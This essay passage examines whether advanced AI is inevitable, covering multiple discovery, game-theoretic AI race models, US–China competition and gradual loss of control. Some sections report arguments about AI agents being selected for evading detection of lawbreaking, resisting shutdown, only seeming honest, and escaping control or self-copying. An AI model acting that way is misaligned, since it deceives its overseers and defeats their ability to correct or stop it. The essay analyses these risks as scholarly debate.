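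### If research never stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease". A capability here means something like flight, rather than a particular aeroplane.

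Suppose nobody funds a certain line of research. Knowledge and instruments keep improving in other fields, until the neglected capability takes so little effort that somebody achieves it almost in passing, or reaches it by another route. Short-term research decisions therefore affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does.

Bostrom thought that if history were run again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or inventions might appear slowly instead. He also thought that the order in which technologies arrive could change their effects on the world, and that people might never use a capability they had. He compared the future to a journey in which we may have no idea where a traveller will be after an hour, yet be confident that she will have arrived after five.

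He also described two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people worked on it. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, would be an example of the second. So nobody can cite the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail, because the conjecture already assumes that no such ban will succeed.

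Bostrom's reasoning shows why a ban would be hard to maintain. Inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips, but they would have to search every office if better methods and cheaper computers eventually let someone train the same system on a desktop machine. But the conjecture has no deadline, so it is compatible with a ban that lasts three hundred years. The lack of a deadline also makes it almost impossible to refute, because any missing technology could still be invented later.

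### Two inventors at once

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the boldest of these claims. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and manner, regardless of what people choose now. They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

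People who argue that advanced AI is inevitable mainly cite multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in England ran his that April. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a nearly identical design the same day.

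Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought such cases were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley similarly found that separate teams had invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time, and that many of the exceptions began as accidents.

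Like the light bulbs of Swan and Edison, these cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. But some of the coincidences are less independent than they look, since two people with the same idea may have got it from the same conversation. Historians still argue about whether Bell and Gray worked separately. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers developing mobile phone standards, using attendance records from 77 meetings and the patents that followed. Attending the same meeting in person made two inventors up to about five times as likely to come up with similar inventions. The likelihood was still low, at no more than 2.3 percentage points, and these engineers had more reason than most to think alike because they were working on a shared standard.

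### The discoveries nobody made

Even if every multiple was independent, it wouldn't follow that somebody will make each possible discovery. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why by imagining a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up and grabs one at random. The apples are possible discoveries, and an apple that two people grab is a multiple.

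There is an average of one hand per apple, but the hands are not spread evenly. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is *m*, the chance that nobody grabs a particular apple is e^(−m), and the chance that exactly one person does is m × e^(−m). When *m* is 1, both are about 37 per cent. So of 1,000 apples, about 368 have no hand on them, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more. Those 264 multiples make up 42 per cent of the 632 apples that somebody grabbed.

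People in that orchard would have missed more than a third of the apples. A historian there would still find multiples everywhere and might well decide that discovery was inevitable, because no list of discoveries includes the ones that were never made.

With an average of three hands per apple, the share of apples that nobody touches falls to 5 per cent and the share of multiples rises to 84 per cent. Frequent multiples therefore suggest that people are finding most of what is there, but only a very high rate shows that they are missing little.

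The share of possible discoveries that people miss also depends on the length of time. If people make each one once a decade on average, they will have missed 37 per cent after ten years but only 5 per cent after thirty. The frequency of multiple discoveries therefore fits Bostrom's claim about the very long run better than it fits a forecast about the next ten years.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who developed the Poisson approach further, thinks that chance is the main cause of scientific discovery, and that logic, genius and the spirit of the age help or limit it. Unlike Price's apples, discoveries also vary in how easy they are to find, and more people pursue the obvious ones. Multiples will therefore be common among obvious discoveries, but they give us little information about the hidden ones.

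### How common are multiples?

Merton had 261 examples of independent discovery in 1961, and an earlier survey had about 150, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). These lists don't show how common independent discovery is, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to estimate the rate, and most of their figures are surprisingly low.

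The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently solved 2.9 per cent of the proteins. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but Clancy estimates from the same survey that the chance for any one project was only about 2.5 per cent. The rate is much lower for patents, where disputes over who invented something first involved about 0.02 per cent of successful American applications filed between 1996 and 2012.

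Computer searches can overcount simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a search that identified 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers checked 80 highly cited ones and confirmed 64, but only 34 of those were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers.

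Clancy then asked how long an idea would take to appear if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of publishing the idea in a typical paper, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent.

Important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and proteins solved by several teams earned 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. This helps to reconcile the low rates with Lemley's finding and with a 2025 study by the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, which found that multiple invention was "extremely common". Lemley and Potter looked at major inventions, whereas most papers and patents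 are minor.

Clancy concludes that the trunk of human knowledge would grow back but that many branches and twigs would not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody recognises beforehand. The goal of advanced AI belongs to the trunk, since people have wanted thinking machines for generations and can easily see their value. Some steps towards it were less obvious. For years, many AI researchers neglected neural networks, which later became the basis of almost everything in the field.

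### Societies that never met

Barnett and colleagues' second body of evidence is the similarity between Aztec and Spanish society. The two had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, yet both had irrigated fields, gridded streets around central plazas, money, dyed cotton and the number zero, as well as kings, nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

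In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which the essay he is answering lists among the things that separate civilisations invented. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long. His other examples are a Greek geared computer from the second century BC, which nobody matched for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly as long.

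The Mesoamericans invented the wheel but did not widely adopt it, so their case is better evidence against the claim that societies must adopt a technology once it exists than against the claim that its invention is inevitable. It still counts against the idea that similar societies end up doing things in roughly the same way.

Invention can also be slow when all the ingredients are available. Étienne Fortier-Dubois has compiled a "tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies, with some 1,700 links showing which led to which. He explains in Asterisk that the links are real constraints, since nobody could forecast the weather before the telegraph could carry reports faster than the wind. But glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, and the first evidence of an hourglass is a painting from 1338, after mechanical clocks had been invented.

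A determinist can answer that Mexico City is full of wheels today. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because any missing technology counts as one that has not arrived yet. The wheels in Mexico City also descend from those the Spanish brought, so they show that inventions spread, not that every society would eventually make them. Determinists could meet the first objection by stating in advance which technology will appear, what it requires and how many years it will take. Barnett and colleagues come closest to this when they predict that AI will eventually do all human jobs, but they give no date.

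Another possible answer is that ancient societies don't count, because only modern ones pursue technology seriously. Heilbroner held a similar view, writing that an economic "force field" makes the path of technology easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas (writing as criticalmaas) examines five possible tests of whether a society was truly technological: monuments, lasting art, good treatment of the population, an ability to survive shocks, and a contribution to the Industrial Revolution. He finds none of them defensible. The last is the most promising, but historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement was decisive, so they also disagree about which earlier technologies mattered. Maas would count all these societies as evidence and weigh each case.

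Maas leaves weighing the evidence for later, and Heilbroner may be right that market competition makes the modern path more predictable. But anyone who dismisses the Aztecs' lack of carts as too old to matter must, by the same standard, dismiss their street grid, and with it half of the Mechanize essay's evidence.

Clancy describes times when modern science also split into separate camps. After the First World War broke out, the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy research fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until peace returned. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans barely touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before the Soviet Union opened up and he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such questions.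 The two sides may have found the same major results, but much of their other work differed for decades.

### Rare events

Some critics of determinism argue that history depends on a few rare moments. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. If he had followed his instructions, there might have been a nuclear war, after which AI research would have been a very low priority.

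Petrov's decision shows that a future with advanced computers was never guaranteed. But a war that ended research would fall outside Bostrom's conjecture, which applies only while research continues. It is much harder to find a single decision that would have permanently kept a surviving, inventive civilisation from developing an important technology. Many accidents have no lasting effect on which technologies get invented. If Bell's lawyer had broken his leg on the way to the patent office, Gray might have become famous, but people would still have had telephones.

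### Whether, when, in what order and in what form

"AI is inevitable" can mean that people will certainly build it, that they will build it by a given date, that it will come before or after some other technology, or that it will take a particular form. The history of large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, leads to a different conclusion about each claim.

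Someone would very likely have built language models eventually. By the late 2010s several companies had the money, chips and text to do it, and the value of a machine that wrote well was obvious. Clancy's evidence suggests that a second discoverer is most likely under these conditions.

It is more doubtful that advanced AI had to arrive when it did. Barnett and colleagues use the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. They take OpenAI's training of GPT-4 in 2022 as a sign that invention follows quickly once it is possible. But the chips existed because people had spent years designing and buying them, so the 2020 date depended on choices too. Drago adds three other choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind these models, when it could have made more money by keeping it secret. OpenAI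 began as a non-profit organisation, with a billion dollars promised by donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT even though most of its staff did not expect a success, and the investment boom followed.

Drago thinks that such decisions brought general AI decades closer, and he cites experts' forecasts of the time remaining, which have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But the forecasts may have shrunk partly because experts discovered that the problem was easier than they had thought, and it would have been just as easy whoever made the discovery. Google had also built its own chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. The claim that these decisions brought general AI a few years closer seems easier to defend than the claim that they brought it decades closer.

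Some technologies have to come after others. Nobody could have built a language model before the computer, for example. But many technologies do not depend on one another in this way. Drago says that people don't need bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and he sees no reason why tools for attacking computer networks must come before tools for defending them. When either technology could come first, the order can depend on the available data as well as on choice. Machines learned to write essays before they could reliably fit a nut, largely because the internet is full of essays but has no comparable record of how a nut feels between the fingers.

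The Mechanize essay is mainly about whether companies should build AI tools that assist workers or agents that replace them, and it argues that agents will win out. In its example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The prediction may be right, but the case of Hall and Héroult has no bearing on it. Multiple discovery could show at most that somebody will invent both the tool and the agent. Which of them people end up using depends on prices, laws and what rivals do.

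### Technical doubts and views of history

Fisher and Severini examined why experts who know the same technology disagree about its future. They divide these experts into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, regard the change as certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, regard it as likely. Modis, a weak sceptic, also makes long-range forecasts but draws different curves from the transformationalists. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that such forecasts are worth making.

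The two authors found that the dispute rests on three questions. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and would we know? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology? Will new ideas keep coming faster than new obstacles? They argue that science cannot settle these questions because the answers depend on people's views of history as well as technical knowledge. Surveys of experts do not avoid the problem. Bostrom relied on them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but one had a response rate of 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of its respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who attend a conference on human-level AI are probably more inclined than most to expect it.

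Several of the doubts that Fisher and Severini collected were technical, and some are now out of date. The economist Daron Acemoglu had argued that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance" where there is no good information about the desired result, and that it was unlikely to produce new insights. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1991, and OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check the answer, but a machine that could only repeat what people had already done would not have found the proof.

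Another worry was "model collapse", in which AI systems deteriorate as they learn from text that other AI systems wrote. It has not stopped progress, whatever its effects in experiments. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the testing organisation METR (November 2026) estimated the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which weakens the argument that AI would succeed only at "easy" tasks with clear answers.

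The economic doubts have held up better. Fisher and Severini cite work suggesting that ideas are getting harder to find, with research productivity halving about every 13 years, and that one slow industry can hold back others that depend on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

It is also unclear whether AI will speed up its own development, as Kurzweil's theory requires. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had devised and the models had not seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and the other 2 per cent. Google DeepMind reported the same month that its progress had not significantly accelerated, although AI was writing most of its production code. But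 in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Machines have now done some things that people doubted they could do at all. This makes it more likely that advanced AI is possible, but it is weak evidence that AI would have been developed whatever anyone chose, because companies achieved these results by trying very hard and spending a great deal of money.

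## Does competition leave developers and states any choice?

The companies that built today's AI systems could have spent the money on something else, but many of their leaders would say that a rival would then have overtaken them. Politicians make the same argument about other countries. This claim of forced adoption could be true even if no invention is inevitable.

### Selection among societies

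Allan Dafoe gave the claim its most general form, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies may choose their technologies freely, for reasons of religion, taste or habit. But a society that turns down a useful technology becomes poorer or weaker than its neighbours, until it copies them or they conquer it. A historian a thousand years later finds the technology everywhere and may wrongly conclude that people had no choice but to adopt it, because the societies that refused it are gone.

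Farming may have spread partly in this way. The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi have argued that the first farmers got no more food for their work than foragers did. If so, something else must explain why farming spread, possibly that farmers were better at fighting and took the foragers' land. Foragers could then have lost their way of life even if they were right to prefer it.

The pressure to adopt new technology varies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is fiercer, because they fear attack or coercion. Competition alone does not explain why Europeans dominated gunpowder technology by the 1700s, even though gunpowder came from China and armies across Eurasia used it expertly. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* attributes their lead to political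 incentives and military conditions that kept rulers at war and learning from it.

Dafoe's theory applies less well to superintelligence than to guns. Selection acts on gains and losses that have already happened, and no state has yet lost anything by lacking superintelligence. A government that feels compelled to build it is responding to a forecast, which may be wrong. The theory also assumes that a technology helps whoever adopts it. Selection would favour the societies that abstained if superintelligence ruined only its makers, and would have no societies left to act on if it killed everyone.

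### Vinge on the futility of bans

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the competitive argument to superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". According to Fisher and Severini, this claim about human competitiveness was new. Vinge had also called the outcome inevitable ten years earlier, but he had not based that claim on competition.

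Vinge's argument, like Kurzweil's about economic suicide, is more persuasive about one country stopping alone than about all countries stopping together. Vinge describes a case in which every government is afraid, so it is unclear who the "someone else" would be.

Vinge thought competition would also defeat attempts to make the machines safe, because rules strict enough to protect people would make a machine less capable, and buyers would prefer the more dangerous models. He denied that anyone could stop superintelligence but allowed that people might influence what kind arrives. He compared its arrival to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

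### Could competition breed selfish machines?

Moravec imagined competition among robot firms driving up prices until humans could not afford to live. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies a similar logic to the machines themselves. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, since companies make many different models, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

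Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it helps the AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy its instructions. Likewise, an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Each company chooses whatever works best for it, even though none of them wants a world run by deceitful machines.

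Hendrycks is no fatalist. He proposes regulation and safer designs, and writes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks has confused natural selection with breeding. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people decided which dogs could reproduce, and many breeds are meek and obedient. People likewise decide which AI systems to train, release and discard, so a model that disobeys its users should have few successors. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival models and redesign whole systems at once, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do not think breeding guarantees safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could do the equivalent with AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous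 if they "went feral" and began copying themselves without supervision.

The comparison with dogs is persuasive as long as breeders can see the traits they are selecting. But Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", which supports Hendrycks's argument. If people reward an AI for seeming honest, they may get one that is good at seeming honest. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already somewhat selfish, so selection does not explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to the Darwinian argument, but it is not very reassuring if the trait arises in some other way.

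### An example with two players

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they say that competition leaves no choice.

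Now suppose that if one or both players race, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that gives each player −10 instead of their usual payoff. Racing alone is then worth half of 4 plus half of −10, or −3. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way.

| You | Your rival | Your payoff without the risk | Your payoff with a 50% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
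| Race | Holds back | 4 | −3 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | −5 |
| Race | Races | 1 | −4.5 |

If you expect your rival to hold back, you now do better by holding back too, because you get 3 instead of −3. If you expect your rival to race, you still do slightly better by racing, because you get −4.5 instead of −5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other.

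The switch comes well below 50 per cent. If the chance of disaster is *p*, racing against a rival who holds back is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*, which falls below 3 once *p* is more than 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent. If the disaster is worth −*D*, the threshold is 1/(4 + *D*), so a worse disaster lowers it, to about one in a thousand at −1,000.

Each player also needs some confidence that the other will hold back, though less as the risk of disaster grows. Holding back leaves a player 14*p* − 1 better off if the rival also holds back, and 1 − *p* worse off if the rival races. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival will hold back is more than (1 − *p*)/(13*p*). This threshold is about 69 per cent when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, 31 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent, and 8 per cent when the risk is 50 per cent.

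Your own fear is not enough to stop you from racing, however. Suppose you put the risk of ruin at 50 per cent and your rival puts it at 2 per cent. Your rival will race whatever you do, because 2 per cent is below the threshold. Once you know this, you will race too, despite your own estimate. Whether rivals are compelled to race therefore depends on what they believe about the danger and about each other. An accident that frightened both sides, or inspectors whom both sides trusted, could change the best choice even if both sides stayed just as selfish.

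### What the larger models add

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they say, a rival might attack the data centres before the work was finished, even at the risk of nuclear war. A machine strong enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could probably overpower their own democracy. These dangers make winning less attractive, so a state that raced to survive would defeat its own purpose.

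They think inspectors could check compliance with an agreement to hold back, because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI. This seems doubtful now that companies develop their most advanced models as commercial products. Inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart, as they would with laboratories that could make either medicines or biological weapons.

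*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model with four possible situations, in which one state leads and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they fear the rival's victory more than the danger, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Both pause if the danger seems bad enough. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may want to pause while the laggard sees a chance to catch up. A leader is sometimes in a position to slow down, as Anthropic apparently judged it was when it delayed training its next model in November 2026.

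*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, although the conditions for one currently look limited. It argues that these conditions are improving, citing an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and polling in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for such a ban. The polls are also weak evidence about whether states will adopt a moratorium, because that depends on what a few officials in Washington and Beijing believe.

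*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that those who are behind in a race are tempted to neglect safety. In its game, unsafe development earns more points than safe development in every round, but the player who chooses it alone bears a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each over the whole game. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, so they do worse once the risk passes about 13 per cent. The players risk only points, and a government might be more cautious or more desperate than they are.

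*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that greater danger does not deter anyone from deploying AI. In its model the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits everyone, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. Greater danger only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it.

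In the two-player example, once your rival is racing, you face the same 50 per cent risk whatever you do, so the risk no longer gives you a reason to hold back. But this is only because the example assumes that two racers create the same risk as one. If your joining in raised the risk from 50 to 55 per cent, perhaps because both sides then skipped safety tests, racing would be worth −5.05 and holding back −5, so you would do better to hold back even though your rival was racing. Whether racing is the better choice therefore depends largely on how much danger a second competitor adds, which nobody has measured.

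### The atomic bomb

The United States started its atomic bomb project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined for that reason and left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building one. He is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience, and the project continued. He recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that other scientists stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, worried about their careers, or were content to let others decide how to use it.

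For much of the war, then, the Americans raced because they believed their rival was still competing, when it had in fact dropped out. Their belief was reasonable given what they knew.

The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joy describes a meeting where some of the physicists suggested ending it. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the soon-to-be-founded United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy finds this reason strange and thinks the project had gathered momentum, with the first test close at hand. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders hoped to avoid an invasion. Some of them were also already thinking about the Soviet Union. Momentum probably mattered, but it was not the only reason the project continued.

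The physicists had even considered a shared catastrophe, because Edward Teller's early calculations suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. (Teller later ruled it out entirely.) By the arithmetic of the two-player example, a risk that small is a reason to stop only if the harm from the disaster is more than about 330,000 times the extra gain from racing alone, and most people would surely judge the end of the world to be worse than that.

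After the war, Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed preventing an arms race by having countries hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

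Distrust may not fully explain why the Baruch Plan failed, though each side wanted the other to go first. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Baruch's sanctions doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. If he wanted one whether or not the Americans kept theirs, he was in a prisoner's dilemma, and better diplomacy might not have helped.

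The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a bomb that works as designed harms only the enemy, at least until the enemy has one too, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it. If governments come to believe in that danger, they will have a reason to hold back that Stalin lacked. Even the two nuclear superpowers later agreed on some limits.

### Are the United States and China racing?

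The United States and China clearly compete in AI, but it is much harder to show that both governments are racing to build superintelligence.

American officials use the language of a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, though Katzke and Futerman thought at the time that the idea had not yet influenced policy much. In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. The plan dealt mainly with commercial and industrial matters, such as building data centres, removing regulations and getting other countries to use American technology.

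The United States also tries to slow China down. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that a new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If Roussel and colleagues are right that the temptation to race is greatest when states are nearly level, a wider American lead could make a pause easier for the United States to accept, though it is unlikely to make China more trusting.

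In September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A surge in official mentions of the phrase would therefore be unreliable evidence of growing interest in superintelligence, because many of them would refer to ordinary software.

China's "AI Plus" policy, announced in August 2025, is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and the country's planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards. A government that believed the warning would have a reason to hold back, though a party journal does not set policy, and a country that is behind in AI has its own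 reasons to recommend caution to the country ahead. China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne, which suggests that its government sees AI as a strategic asset.

The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence comes largely from companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, it argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But Alibaba sells computing power, and announcing a grand goal helps advertise it. Wu's announcement is better evidence of what Alibaba wants customers and investors to think than of what the Chinese government has decided.

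Some scholars have long distrusted talk of an AI race. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and treat other countries as enemies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence at the time that China was racing towards superintelligence, though a secret programme would leave little. But governments have overestimated their rivals before. Around 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that the United States had more.

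People who talk about a race can also benefit from doing so. An American company can cite China when it wants lighter regulation or cheaper electricity, and a Chinese company can cite America when it wants subsidies. The threat might still be real, but these warnings are weaker evidence of it than warnings that went against the companies' interests would be.

Even if both governments are racing, coming second may do less harm than they think. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a very sudden leap in military power and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, a rival could keep up. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that may be missing in war, where complexity and uncertainty have often frustrated plans for automation. AI has advanced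 much since then, but an army still has to collect reliable data, train its soldiers and change the way it gives orders. If that takes years, a country that develops the technology a few months after its rival may face very little military disadvantage.

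## Could people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up?

Some writers fear that people could lose control through thousands of ordinary decisions to let a machine do a task because it does it better. This would be less noticeable than a race, in which governments and companies know they are competing.

Suppose a bus company lets a program draw up its timetable. The timetable improves, so the company lets the program assign drivers and order fuel too. Ten years later, the people who once did this work have retired, and the network has grown too complex for anyone to plan on paper. Switching the program off would leave half the town without buses, though nobody at the company ever decided to depend on the program.

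This argument from drift combines forced adoption with lock-in. It does not assume that invention is inevitable, so someone can accept it and still believe that people did not have to write the program.

### From Butler to Kaczynski

The novelist Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter he sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He applied Darwin's theory to machines. People were constantly improving them, he wrote, and more and more people spent their lives tending them. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, though he expected machines to treat us kindly because they would need our services. He called on people to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun.

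Butler was partly joking, and his proof fails because a farmer who refuses to destroy his pump may simply want the water. But he saw that people could become unable to give up machines even if the machines never fought them.

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast that people cannot intervene before it has finished. Even with an off switch, they may learn too late that they should have pressed it. Wiener argued that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

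In a passage that Kurzweil printed and Joy reprinted, Theodore Kaczynski assumed that computer scientists would build machines that do everything better than people. He thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make intelligently. By then, people would depend on the machines so much that switching them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power voluntarily, or machines to seize it. In his account, people lose control by getting used to gradual change, the same process that Danny Hillis had described to reassure Joy.

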